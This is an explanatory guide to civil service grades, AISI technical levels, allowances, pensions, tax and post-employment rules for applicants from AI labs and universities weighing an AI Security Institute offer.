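# Civil service grades and pay at the UK AI Security Institute: a guide for applicants from labs and universities

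## How civil service grades and the institute's levels correspond

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test advanced AI systems for serious risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control, and develop ways to reduce those risks. According to its *Careers* page, AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and launched at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023. Much of its work resembles that of a research group in an AI company or a university, but AISI describes itself on its home page as a directorate, which is a large division of a government department. The researchers it employs directly are therefore civil servants. Every civil service post has a grade, which determines the range of basic pay and roughly indicates the holder's responsibility.

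AISI's base salaries still follow the pay bands of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so those are the bands to compare them with for now. AISI belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and split its work among three departments. MPs took evidence on the decision in September at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) hearing. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) fact sheet, responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. AISI's careers page still named DSIT in November 2026. DSIT also kept recruiting under its old name, and told applicants in its *Senior Policy Advisor* advert of September 2026 that the posts would end up in one of the new departments.

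### The grade ladder

Four grades below the Senior Civil Service (SCS) matter to most applicants. From lowest to highest, they are Higher Executive Officer (HEO), Senior Executive Officer (SEO), Grade 7 and Grade 6. Grade 6 outranks Grade 7 despite its lower number. The SCS has three main pay bands, for deputy directors, directors and directors general.

The table describes a typical post at each grade. The company and university columns compare posts by the scope of the work, and are approximate because employers divide levels differently.

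| Grade | Typical responsibility | Line management | AI company (approximate) | University (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEO | Carries out analysis or projects within a plan that someone else has set | Often none | Junior engineer or research assistant | Research assistant or new postdoctoral researcher |
| SEO | Runs a policy topic or project and deals directly with other departments | None, or a few junior staff | Engineer or scientist with a few years' experience | Experienced postdoctoral researcher |
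| Grade 7 | Leads a specialist area or policy team and writes its strategy | Usually a small team | Senior engineer or scientist, or team lead | Lecturer or senior research fellow |
| Grade 6 | Heads a large team or a whole service | A team, often including Grade 7s | Staff engineer or scientist, or engineering manager | Associate professor with a research group |
| SCS 1, deputy director | Runs a division made up of several teams | Grade 6s and Grade 7s | Head of a research area | Head of department |
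| SCS 2, director | Runs a directorate | Deputy directors | Vice-president | Dean of a faculty |
| SCS 3, director general | Runs a group of directorates | Directors | Executive reporting to the chief executive | Deputy vice-chancellor |

DSIT's vacancies show what work at the lower grades involves. The HEO post in *AI Adoption & Preparedness Analyst* (2026) involves building statistical models of what drives firms to adopt AI and leading research projects. DSIT mentions management only as a skill the analyst will have the chance to build. In 2024, DSIT advertised for an SEO adviser on economic security who would shape papers for a National Security Council meeting and negotiate with other departments, again with no staff to manage.

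Formal management duties appear at Grade 7. DSIT's *Lead DevOps Engineer* (2026) describes a Grade 7 engineer who automates how a broadband programme builds and releases its software, and who owns the long-term strategy for that work. The engineer also line-manages junior engineers, agreeing their objectives and managing their performance. DSIT's *Head of Data Services* (2026) describes a post one grade higher, at Grade 6. Its holder sets the technical direction of the data platform that analysts across the department use, manages a team of engineers and represents DSIT in technical groups across government. These are single posts, and a specialist at either grade may manage fewer people or none.

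Senior Civil Service posts mostly involve running organisations. The UK Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* list of positions includes a Deputy Director for AI Capability, a Director for Security and Online Harms and a Director General for Science. Ollie Ilott, also a director general, took charge of the government's new AI Taskforce in August 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Few researchers from labs or universities will join at these grades, though they may well report to someone who holds one.

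### AISI's own levels

AISI places its technical staff on its own scale, which runs from Level 3 to Level 7 in current adverts. The total package at each level combines a base salary from the pay band of a civil service grade with a technical allowance that AISI adds. The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* advert of August 2026. The grade column is an inference, which the next part explains.

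| AISI level | Total package | Base salary | Technical allowance | Probable grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | HEO |
| Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | SEO |
| Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | Grade 7 |
| Level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | Grade 6 |
| Level 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | Grade 6 |

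A later advert, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* vacancy with a deadline of 30 September 2026, has the same figures. Older adverts list lower base salaries. The institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* (2026), which closed on 8 March, lists bases of £35,720 at Level 3, £42,495 at Level 4, £55,805 at Level 5 and £68,770 at Levels 6 and 7, although the total packages are the same as in August. Job boards keep old adverts online for months, so an applicant who finds these lower figures is probably looking at an out-of-date pay table.

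AISI's level numbers rise with seniority while civil service grade numbers fall, so the two are easy to confuse. Level 7 is the top of AISI's advertised scale and, judging by its base salary, appears to correspond to Grade 6 rather than Grade 7.

### Working out the grade behind a level

AISI does not state a civil service grade for any level in these adverts, but you can usually work it out from the base salary. Under DSIT's standard terms, new entrants should expect to start at the minimum of the pay band. If AISI follows the same rule, each base salary in its table should equal the London minimum of a DSIT grade.

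DSIT publishes its pay bands in two ways. Some adverts give separate national and London ranges. For Grade 7 in June 2026, the national range was £56,850–£63,980 and the London range was £61,620–£68,570. Other adverts give a single range from the national minimum to the London maximum, which for Grade 7 was £56,850–£68,570. The single range doesn't show the London minimum, which falls somewhere within it.

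Two of the four base salaries match exactly:

- **Level 3 and HEO.** The base is £39,850. DSIT offered a London range of £39,850–£43,020 for its HEO analyst in May 2026.
- **Level 5 and Grade 7.** The base is £61,620, which is the London minimum for the Grade 7 post that DSIT advertised in June 2026.

Level 4's earlier base of £42,495 equals the London minimum of the SEO post that DSIT advertised in 2024. Its current base of £47,355 has no exact match, but it falls within the merged range of £44,620–£52,090 that DSIT offered its senior policy advisors in September 2026. Those posts are very probably SEO posts too, as the part on job titles explains, and a London minimum of £47,355 would fit the range well.

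By elimination, Levels 6 and 7 correspond to Grade 6. Their base of £74,605 is about £6,000 above the top of the London band for Grade 7, so it cannot be a Grade 7 minimum. It is also below the Senior Civil Service, where the Home Office was advertising a deputy director-level post from £81,000. It falls inside the merged Grade 6 range of £69,675–£82,860 that DSIT advertised in May 2026, but DSIT did not give the London minimum separately, so this match is a little weaker than those for Levels 3 and 5.

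If the inference is right, a move from Level 6 to Level 7 changes the allowance but not the grade, so it would not count as a promotion in civil service terms.

This comparison is more reliable when the figures come from the same pay round. In March 2026, AISI was still using £42,495 for Level 4, almost two years after DSIT advertised that figure as its SEO minimum, and DSIT had probably raised the minimum by then. The move to the Cabinet Office could change the figures again, though perhaps not by much. A Cabinet Office Grade 7 vacancy listed with DSIT's May advert had a range of £57,204–£68,558, within a few hundred pounds of DSIT's at both ends.

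In October 2025, DSIT also published an official list of its junior posts, with the unit, grade, pay scale and senior reporting post for each (DSIT 2025). The list shows which grades a unit employs, but not which AISI level goes with which grade, because it uses generic job titles such as "DSIT Officer".

### What a level involves

The AI Security Institute's 2026 *Workstream Lead* advert is the clearest public account of a single level. The post is at Level 6 and pays £125,000–£135,000. A workstream is a research team with its own subject, such as cyber capability, chemical and biological risk or loss of control. The lead recruits and manages the team, writes its research strategy, oversees its evaluations and other technical work, and may run a portfolio of research by outside groups. The lead is also part of AISI's wider leadership team and deals with officials, companies and academics.

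AISI's selection criteria follow from those duties. It asks for experience of leading multidisciplinary teams and mentoring junior colleagues, and the ability to explain technical findings to non-technical people. At interview, candidates present their strategic vision for a priority workstream. A researcher who has never led a team would struggle to meet these criteria, however strong their publication record. The post reports to the deputy director of the Research Unit, as a Grade 6 normally would, which is consistent with the grade the base salary suggests.

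But Level 6 need not always mean management. In its March 2026 advert for the agentic risk team, the AI Security Institute said it would consider research scientists at junior, senior, staff and principal level, and might separately offer a management role to someone who could lead the workstream. These titles are common in technology companies, where staff and principal scientists often have great technical influence and no direct reports. AISI used the same titles in its autumn advert for the misuse red team.

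AISI does not match the four names to the five levels in either advert. "Junior" presumably includes Level 3 and "principal" presumably reaches Level 7, but the boundaries between the names are guesswork, so the level number in an offer is a safer guide to pay than the name. In August 2025 AISI gave the usual pay of its "senior technical staff" as £105,000–£145,000, which corresponds to Levels 5 to 7 in the current table. That phrase may also cover staff and principal scientists, so the range does not show the level of a "senior research scientist".

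The choice between research scientist and research engineer is separate from seniority. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that scientists typically choose the questions and are responsible for the conclusions, while engineers build the systems needed to run the experiments at scale. Both jobs use the same pay table, and AISI lets people move between them.

### Misleading job titles

The same job title often means a different level of seniority in the civil service than in a company. Applicants are most likely to misread "senior policy advisor". DSIT graded its 2024 post with that title as SEO, a middle grade three steps below deputy director. DSIT left the grade out of the September 2026 advert, but the salary starts at £44,620, the same as for an SEO analyst post at the Government Digital Service that summer, so the title almost certainly still means SEO.

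The title "Research Director" can mislead in the other direction. A civil service director belongs to SCS band 2 and normally runs a directorate, and AISI as a whole is a directorate. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) advert was for someone to direct one of three technical teams, or to propose and build a new one. AISI wanted people who had led research teams, either in senior, staff or principal roles in industry or as the head of an academic laboratory. The advert gave AISI's ordinary salary range for senior technical staff, with room for a higher salary, but no civil service grade. The job is senior, but the title does not make its holder a director in the civil service sense. AISI generally uses these terms loosely, and also calls its Talent and Operations group, which sits inside the institute, a directorate.

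Other technical titles don't reliably indicate grade either, so two posts with the same title can be compared only when the grade of each is known. A Lead DevOps Engineer was a Grade 7 at DSIT and a Grade 6 at the Ministry of Justice in the same month. The Home Office advertised for one Chief Technology Officer at SCS band 1 and another at SCS band 2.

### Posts outside the technical scale

AISI also employs policy analysts, recruiters, operations staff and others who do not receive the technical allowance. Essentially their whole salary comes from the ordinary pay band for their grade, and the five levels do not apply to them.

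For example, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Workplace Technology Engineer* in May 2026. The engineer builds internal tools and automates AISI's own processes, such as approving spending and setting up accounts for new staff. Candidates need to write Python or JavaScript and to have used AI in real workflows. The job sounds technical, but AISI mentions no technical allowance, and the salary range of £56,850–£68,570 is the same as DSIT's merged Grade 7 range. New entrants should expect the minimum, which at Grade 7 is £56,850 outside London and £61,620 in London. The duties include no line management, so this also appears to be a Grade 7 job with no staff to manage.

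A Level 5 research engineer in London probably has the same grade and the same £61,620 base, but receives at least £105,000 in total. The difference of £43,380 or more depends on whether AISI classes the post as technical, and the ability to program does not decide that. In November 2026, AISI's careers page listed a vacancy for a Workplace Technology Engineer but no open technical roles. Applicants can usually identify a technical post from the salary section of the advert, which gives a level or a separate figure for the allowance.

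## How base salary, DDaT allowances and the technical allowance fit together

Civil servants at the same grade can earn very different amounts, because base salary and allowances follow separate rules. An allowance is extra pay that a department offers for skills it cannot easily recruit at the grade's base salary. Many departments pay allowances to software developers, data scientists and similar staff through the DDaT pay framework, a cross-government scheme for digital, data and technology jobs. AISI pays its technical staff a much larger allowance under its own arrangement.

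### Who sets pay

Below the Senior Civil Service, each department sets its own pay within limits that the Cabinet Office publishes every year. The *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) allows a department to increase its total pay bill by up to 3.5% in the 2026/27 financial year. Departments decide how to divide the increase among staff, so an individual's rise may be more or less than 3.5%.

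A new allowance, or an increase to an existing one, normally uses up part of the 3.5%. Departments that wanted to exceed that figure this year had to apply to the Cabinet Office and the Treasury by 31 October 2026 and show how savings would cover the cost. The Cabinet Office considers these requests only in exceptional cases, and rules out any that include automatic rises for length of service.

AISI changed department after the guidance came out. The *AI Security Institute* page on GOV.UK now lists it under the Cabinet Office, which will presumably set its base salaries in future. The guidance allows departments to propose new pay structures after such a reorganisation. But on 12 October, AISI's job board still had a vacancy with the August pay table.

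Departments have much less freedom over Senior Civil Service pay, which the government sets centrally.

### How the DDaT pay framework works

The scheme is now called the Government Digital, Data and Cyber Pay Framework, though AISI's adverts still use the older abbreviation, DDaT. According to Civil Service World, the government introduced the scheme in about 2020 for six jobs in high demand, including software developer and data scientist. By 2024, 35 organisations had adopted it. The government keeps the framework private to protect what a minister called "market sensitivities", so outsiders can see the rates only where a department publishes its own.

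The process has five steps:

1. The department makes a business case for adopting the framework and agrees it with the pay team at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which leads digital work across government. The Government Chief People Officer, or someone in an equivalent post, can approve the case if the jobs match the standard profiles.
2. The department works out which of its posts qualify. The eligible roles come from the government's list of digital and data jobs and a similar list for cyber security.
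3. The department scores each person's skills against the profile for their job. This is the capability assessment.
4. The department uses the result to set the allowance, which it pays on top of the base salary.
5. The department reassesses the person's skills every year.

Departments usually pay for these allowances by spending less on contractors, and the Cabinet Office does not count the cost towards the 3.5% limit. A department therefore has a good reason to use the framework for any post that fits it. According to the UK government's *Digital, data and AI specialists* page, the government approved an updated version for all departments in March 2025, on the basis that they would fund it by cutting spending on outside suppliers.

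### The Home Office as an example

The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* page gives the 2026/27 starting salaries and, for each grade, a "cash target", the maximum total of base salary and allowance.

| Grade | Minimum base, national | Minimum base, London | Maximum cash target | Maximum allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEO | £49,850 | £53,850 | £57,400 | £7,550 |
| Grade 7 | £62,732 | £66,732 | £80,400 | £17,668 |
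| Grade 6 | £76,879 | £80,879 | £95,600 | £18,721 |

The maximum allowance in each row is the cash target minus the national minimum base salary. London staff start on a higher base salary, so if the same target applies to them, their maximum allowance is smaller. For a Grade 7 in London, it would then be £13,668.

Candidates accept a provisional job offer before they know their total pay. The Home Office then sends them an online assessment, in which they rate themselves on the six skills named in the job advert and give evidence for each rating. They have 10 working days to complete it, and the Home Office takes up to 10 more to decide. The result determines the candidate's proficiency level, which determines the allowance. This happens during the pre-employment and security checks, so it need not delay the start date.

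The page does not list the proficiency levels. The Home Office has a separate allowance for digital and data staff, with four proficiency levels listed on its page *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?* as Baseline, Practitioner, Expert and Guru. Staff at Baseline are fully competent in the job and get no extra money. A Grade 7 in a data job gets £4,261 as a Practitioner, £7,102 as an Expert and £9,950 as a Guru.

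Neither allowance is pensionable, so the Home Office makes no pension contribution on it. Staff have no contractual right to keep the Pay Framework Allowance. The Home Office reviews it every year, can reduce or withdraw it at any time, and pays it only while the person stays in a qualifying role. The Home Office normally gives three months' notice before cutting the recruitment and retention allowance.

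### AISI's technical allowance

AISI says its technical posts are outside the DDaT pay framework because they require in-depth expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. It gives the same reason in its August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, who plans and runs research projects but need not be a machine learning researcher. The arrangement therefore covers some posts that support research as well as those that carry it out.

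The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not publish a scoring system like the Home Office's, and says only that it benchmarks salaries to the scope of the role and the candidate's relevant experience. In its 2025 *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* advert, AISI promised that a talent partner, the recruiter assigned to each candidate, would explain the internal benchmarking. The total packages are round numbers and the allowances are not, which suggests that AISI decides the total first and then sets the allowance to cover the difference between the base salary and that total.

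The AI Security Institute (AISI) explains on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that the allowance is part of the salary, arrives with it in each paycheck and can be spent on anything. Applicants from outside government sometimes take "allowance" to mean money for expenses. In its 2026 adverts, AISI also calls base salary plus allowance "take-home salary", but its figures are before tax, whereas the phrase ordinarily means pay after tax in Britain.

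The main practical difference between the base salary and the allowance is that the AI Security Institute pays pension contributions only on the base salary. It contributes 28.97%, which at Level 5 is about £17,850 a year, the same as for any other Grade 7 on £61,620.

One advert contradicts this. The April 2026 advert for *Research Scientist, AISI* gives the employer's pension contribution as £24,624, which is 28.97% of the whole £85,000 Level 4 package. On the Level 4 base salary at the time, £42,495, the contribution would have been about £12,310. The larger figure is probably a mistake caused by standard wording in civil service adverts, which applies the percentage to the headline salary. The same wording gives the right figure in the *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert because that post has no allowance. AISI says in several other places that it contributes on base salary only, so the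 lower figure is the safer assumption unless an offer letter states a higher one.

### Whether the allowance is guaranteed

No public source states whether AISI's technical allowance is contractual, how often AISI reviews it or whether it has an end date. The Home Office's rules show what a civil service employer can do with an allowance, but they do not bind AISI. The terms and conditions document that DSIT attached to the April research scientist advert, or the employment contract, may answer these questions.

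The rules may also change. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was recruiting an SEO to work on pay, including its technical allowance and ways of retaining staff. AISI described these as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. It also said that success in the job would include "improved clarity and momentum" on the allowance, so it seems to have thought the allowance still needed work.

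Some AISI posts are temporary, and an allowance attached to one would end with the job, whether or not it was contractual. Departments normally have to hire through fair and open competition, but the law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, approve exceptions. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because it was competing for people who expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI appoint a limited number of specialists without the usual competition, provided it still interviewed them on technical and behavioural criteria.

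Departments use these exceptions to bring in scarce skills for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a software engineering manager, a research engineer and a lead research engineer at AISI, all on 24-month appointments. AISI's *UX Engineer* advert of August 2024, published when it was called the AI Safety Institute, offered a term of 12 to 24 months.

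### One grade, three salaries

These three examples show how the different rules affect pay for a Grade 7 in London in 2026, assuming that AISI's Level 5 corresponds to Grade 7, as its base salary suggests.

| Post | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 7 at DSIT, starting salary with no allowance | £61,620 | None | £61,620 |
| Senior user researcher at GDS | £61,620 | £500–£10,300 | £62,120–£71,920 |
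| AISI Level 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |

The middle row comes from the Government Digital Service's *Senior User Researcher* (2026) advert, for a role studying how people use the GOV.UK website. GDS sets the salary according to the person's capability, and offers the same £500–£10,300 allowance on top of the lower base salary outside London. At the Home Office, by contrast, the allowance appears to shrink as the base salary rises.

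The smallest allowance at AISI's Level 5 is more than four times the largest one at GDS. AISI pays more for skills that AI companies compete for, which the grade does not measure. Seniority does not explain the gap, since the GDS researcher also leads projects and manages junior colleagues.

The pay range at both employers spans about £10,000. At GDS, a better result in the yearly capability assessment could raise someone's pay within that range. AISI has not published how its staff move from £105,000 towards £115,000, or whether they do so without changing level.

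### What changed between 2025 and 2026

When AISI raised the base salaries in its adverts in 2026, it cut the technical allowance to match. At Level 5 the figures were:

| Part of the package | 2025 advert | August 2026 advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £55,805 | £61,620 | +£5,815 |
| Technical allowance | £49,195–£59,195 | £43,380–£53,380 | −£5,815 |
| Total package | £105,000–£115,000 | £105,000–£115,000 | None |

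A new recruit on the August terms therefore gets the same total salary as one on the 2025 terms. The only gain is in the employer's pension contribution, which rises by about £1,685 a year (28.97% of £5,815). At the other levels, base salaries also rose, by between £4,130 (Level 3) and £5,835 (Levels 6 and 7), and allowances fell by the same amounts.

The Level 5 base rose by just over 10%, far more than a normal annual increase. AISI had probably left the figure in its adverts unchanged for some time and then updated it all at once. The AI Safety Institute was already advertising a Level 5 base of £55,805 in August 2024. Its salary range covering Levels 4 and 5 was £85,000–£115,000 then and has not changed in the two years since.

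These figures are for new recruits and don't show what happened to people already at AISI. If AISI treats existing staff the same way, a rise in base salary would reduce their allowance and leave their total pay unchanged. It may instead have let them keep their existing allowance. Applicants who expect to stay for several years may want to find out which approach AISI takes.

The pay guidance may partly explain why the totals haven't changed. Allowances under the DDaT pay framework don't count towards the 3.5% limit, but AISI's technical posts are outside the framework. Unless AISI has a separate exemption, a bigger technical allowance for existing staff would count towards the limit and leave less for everyone else's pay rises.

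### Pay in the Senior Civil Service

The government sets Senior Civil Service pay each year after advice from the Senior Salaries Review Body, an independent panel. The UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* gives these ranges from 1 April 2026:

| Pay band | Usual title | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SCS 1 | Deputy director | £86,000–£117,800 |
| SCS 2 | Director | £105,000–£162,500 |
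| SCS 3 | Director general | £135,000–£208,100 |

Each minimum is £5,000 higher than the year before, though some departments still used the old minimums in their June adverts. People already in the Senior Civil Service also received a 2.5% rise, and deputy directors whose performance was at least satisfactory got a further £750 to £3,000.

A Level 7 researcher at AISI earns £145,000, which is £27,200 more than the top of the deputy director range. Even the lowest Level 6 package, £125,000, is above that range. AISI's workstream leads may therefore earn more than the deputy director who manages them. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert offered £100,000–£162,500, so even the head of the institute would earn much less than a Level 7 researcher if they started near the bottom of that range.

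The gap is smaller once pensions are included, because only £74,605 of the researcher's £145,000 counts towards the employer's contribution, while a deputy director's pay is nearly all base salary. Departments can pay a "pivotal role allowance" to senior civil servants in critical posts, but the UK government restricts it to people already in the job and likely to leave. Departments therefore cannot use it to attract new recruits, which is the purpose of AISI's technical allowance. The pivotal role allowance is also non-pensionable, and departments must pay it in instalments as the person meets agreed milestones.

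Official records can make highly paid AISI staff look more senior than they are. The Civil Service Commission lists the three AISI engineers and managers on 24-month appointments under "PB2", normally the pay band for directors. It probably classified them by total pay, since packages at Level 5 and above exceed £100,000, the minimum for a director at the time. A research engineer listed this way almost certainly doesn't hold a director's grade.

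## Comparing an offer with a lab or university salary

In London, AISI pays its technical staff much more than universities do and much less than the leading AI companies. A Level 5 researcher on £110,000 earns more than the minimum salary for a professor at Imperial College London, but less than half the lowest salary Anthropic offered London alignment researchers in 2026.

Pensions, tax and shares change the comparison, so it helps to work through an offer in this order:

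1. Compare yearly cash before tax. Count AISI's technical allowance as salary, and leave out bonuses.
2. Work out how much pension each job would earn you, which can differ greatly from what the employer pays in.
3. Calculate take-home pay, especially if either salary is above £100,000.
4. List shares and bonuses separately, because their value is uncertain.
5. Check how each job would limit the work you can take afterwards.

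### Cash at AI companies

The closest match to AISI's work is Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a London post testing whether safety techniques still work when a model tries to defeat them. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* involve developing the companies' main models. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Model Deployment* involves helping to run ChatGPT and is for engineers with at least five years' experience.

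| London post | Date of advert or stored copy | Published salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | June 2026 | £260,000–£370,000 |
| Anthropic, science of scaling | March 2026 | £260,000–£630,000 |
| OpenAI, training researcher | June 2026 | £170,000–£445,000 |
| OpenAI, software engineer | November 2026 | £194,000–£280,000 |

The widest ranges probably cover several levels of seniority, so the bottom of the range is the safer figure to compare until a recruiter names your level. The ranges also change quickly. In a copy of its alignment advert saved in January 2026, Anthropic listed £250,000–£270,000, and the top of the range rose by £100,000 over about the next five months.

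Neither company puts a value on its shares or describes a UK pension. OpenAI promises its software engineer "generous equity" and a possible bonus, but the benefits it lists are American, including a 401(k) retirement account. UK law requires employers to enrol most staff in a pension and pay in at least 3% of a band of earnings, about £1,320 a year at these salaries. A company may pay in much more, but only the offer documents will show how much.

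Google DeepMind publishes no salary for two London posts, *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* and *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026). For the US version of the safety post, it lists a salary of $174,000–$253,000, a 15% bonus target and equity. Converting that salary to pounds would not give a reliable London figure, because companies often pay differently in the two countries. Averages on salary websites come from whoever chooses to report their pay, so a written offer is much better evidence.

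### Cash at universities and the Alan Turing Institute

Most UK universities use a national pay spine, a numbered list of salaries that employers and unions negotiate each year. The current round covers 138 institutions, according to UCEA's *2026-27 New JNCHES pay round* (2026), the employers' record of the talks. The University of Sussex's *Update on national pay negotiations* (2026) reports a final offer from employers of 2% on every point from 1 August. Members of all five unions had rejected it by August, so the August 2025 spine was still the last one agreed. On that spine, UCB, a university in Birmingham, pays £42,254 at point 33 and £58,225 at point 44. London universities usually add a London allowance.

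Postdoctoral posts in AI safety start at about £45,000 in London. In March 2026, King's College London (2026) offered £45,031–£63,350 for research on detecting deception and other harmful intentions inside language models, on a contract ending in October 2027. *Research Fellow* (I-Chun, 2026) advertised a two-year AI safety post at University College London (UCL) for £45,103–£52,586, plus an allowance of up to £5,000. OpenAI funded that post through a grant that AISI awarded. AISI's lowest technical salary, £65,000 at Level 3, exceeds both ranges.

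UCL's *Lecturer / Associate Professor in Energy Innovation* (2026), a permanent post that involves machine learning, pays £68,284–£76,244. Imperial College London's *Payscale for Academic grades* starts associate professors at £85,873 and professors at £98,149 from August 2026.

Universities and the civil service use similar names for different grades. The UCL postdoc is on "Grade 7", which starts at £45,103, whereas a civil service Grade 7 in London starts at £61,620. At King's, Grade 7 is senior to Grade 6, the reverse of the civil service order.

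The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, pays its junior researchers about as much as a university does. In August 2026 it offered a research engineer £45,505–£51,241 on a 12-month contract to work on using AI to protect infrastructure from cyber-attacks. Senior research associates could earn £57,000–£58,482.

The Alan Turing Institute's most senior researchers earn roughly as much as AISI staff at Level 5. Its *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* post, advertised in October 2026, is permanent and pays £96,000–£115,000. The scientist sets a research agenda, manages a team and helps raise money for it. These duties are closer to those of an AISI workstream lead, who is at Level 6 and earns more.

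### What the civil service pension is worth

Most civil servants join alpha, a defined-benefit pension. It pays an income for life that depends on salary and length of service, and investment returns don't affect it. Members earn 2.32% of their pensionable pay for each year of work, according to the Civil Service Pension Scheme. At AISI only the base salary is pensionable, so at Level 5 the calculation is:

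£61,620 × 2.32% = £1,430

One year at AISI therefore adds about £1,430 to the researcher's yearly pension. The scheme raises each year's amount in line with consumer prices until retirement, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Four years on the same salary would build up a pension of about £5,720 a year in today's money. The normal pension age is the member's State Pension age, as NERC, a public research funder, told staff due to join the scheme.

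AISI's 28.97% contribution is the employer's share of the cost of the whole scheme and doesn't go into a personal account. According to the *Civil Service Pension Scheme Great Britain 2024 Actuarial Valuation Results*, employers should start paying a revised rate in April 2027. The change will not affect the 2.32% that members earn.

Two simple methods give rough estimates of what the pension is worth. Someone who draws £1,430 a year for 20 years receives £28,600 in today's money. HM Revenue and Customs multiplies each year's new pension by 16 when it checks pension savings against the tax-free limit, which gives about £22,900. A 30-year-old may reasonably value the pension at less because they will wait more than 35 years for it.

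Employees also contribute to their pensions. The Civil Service Pension Scheme's *alpha contributions explained* lists a 2025/26 rate of 7.35% on pensionable pay between £56,001 and £150,000. At Level 5 that is £4,529 a year, which comes out of salary before income tax.

Alpha is worth much less to someone who leaves within two years. Defence Equipment & Support (2021), part of the Ministry of Defence, told new staff that such leavers get back their own contributions, less tax, but not the employer's. They may be able to transfer the pension to another scheme instead. A 12-month appointment is too short to qualify, and a 24-month one probably qualifies only if the person completes it.

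People who leave the UK after qualifying keep the pension they have earned and can claim it from abroad. They generally can't transfer it to a pension held as an investment account, because the law bars such transfers from unfunded public schemes.

New civil servants can choose an investment pension, called partnership, instead of alpha. The employer pays in a percentage that rises with the employee's age, and also matches the employee's contributions up to 3% of pensionable pay. At Level 5, the match is worth up to £1,849 a year. Members normally keep the whole account when they leave, so partnership may suit someone who expects to stay for only a year.

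### Tax above £100,000

Most people in the UK pay no income tax on their first £12,570, which is called the personal allowance. Above £100,000, they lose £1 of the allowance for every £2 they earn. In the 2026/27 tax year, an extra £100 in this range costs:

- £40 in income tax on the £100 itself
- £20 in income tax on £50 that was previously tax-free
- £2 in National Insurance

The combined rate is therefore 62% up to £125,140, where the allowance runs out, and 47% above that.

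The whole difference between the bottom and top of Level 5 falls in the 62% range, even after pension contributions. A researcher who negotiates £115,000 instead of £105,000 keeps £3,800 of the extra £10,000, or about £317 a month. Someone repaying a student loan at 9% keeps £2,900. AISI lets some staff work in Edinburgh. People who live in Scotland pay Scottish income tax and keep about £3,050 before any loan repayment.

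Parents can lose more, because a family in England can't get 30 hours a week of funded childcare if either parent expects to earn more than £100,000 in the tax year. The same limit applies across the UK to Tax-Free Childcare, which is worth up to £2,000 a year for most children. Families lose all of this support once either parent passes the limit, so a small pay rise can leave them worse off.

The limit applies to income after pension contributions. At the 2025/26 contribution rate, a Level 5 researcher on £105,000 has about £100,471 of income counted towards the limit. An extra pension contribution of £471 would bring this down to the limit if the researcher has no other income, such as savings interest. On £110,000, the extra contribution would be about £5,471, but it would reduce take-home pay by only about £2,190. At the lab salaries listed above, few people could contribute enough to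 get under the limit.

### Shares, bonuses and outside income

Shares may be worth more than the rest of a lab offer, or very little. An offer normally states the number of shares or their value in pounds or dollars, and includes a vesting schedule, which sets when the employee receives them. Employees who leave usually lose any unvested shares. If the company isn't on a stock exchange, employees may also have to wait for it to arrange a sale.

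Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so its shares have a market price. But Google DeepMind tells London applicants that share grants are discretionary and not guaranteed. When shares vest, UK employees usually pay tax on them as salary, at 47% for someone already earning more than £125,140. For a cautious comparison, applicants can first count the shares as zero, then add their after-tax value as a separate, optimistic case.

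Applicants who hold shares in a lab may have a conflict of interest. The Civil Service Management Code requires staff to declare shares that they could benefit through their official position, including those held by a partner or children. Their department can then tell them whether to keep or sell the shares, or how to manage them. A researcher who tests a company's models could affect its reputation, so they would almost certainly need to declare shares in that company. AISI might ask them to sell the shares or stay off work involving the company, but it hasn't described its approach in its job adverts.

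Civil servants also need permission for outside work that might affect their job. Paid consulting for an AI company that AISI tests would be hard to justify. Occasional teaching is less likely to cause a problem but still needs checking before it starts.

### Limits on later jobs

Civil servants who leave for outside jobs are subject to the business appointment rules, which aim to stop them from using inside information or contacts to benefit a new employer. The rules vary by grade:

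- **Director general and above.** They must apply before taking any outside job in the two years after they leave. The Civil Service Commission has handled these cases since October 2025.
- **Director and below.** They apply to their own department, and only if the new job meets certain conditions. For deputy directors and below, the rules normally last one year, though a department can extend this to two for particular posts.

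All of AISI's technical levels appear to be below deputy director, so even a Level 7 researcher on £145,000 comes under the lighter rules on taking jobs after leaving the civil service. But many researchers will probably need to apply for approval before they join a lab. They must apply if, for example, they have had official dealings with the new employer or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. AISI's technical staff test several companies' models before release, so they could easily meet both conditions.

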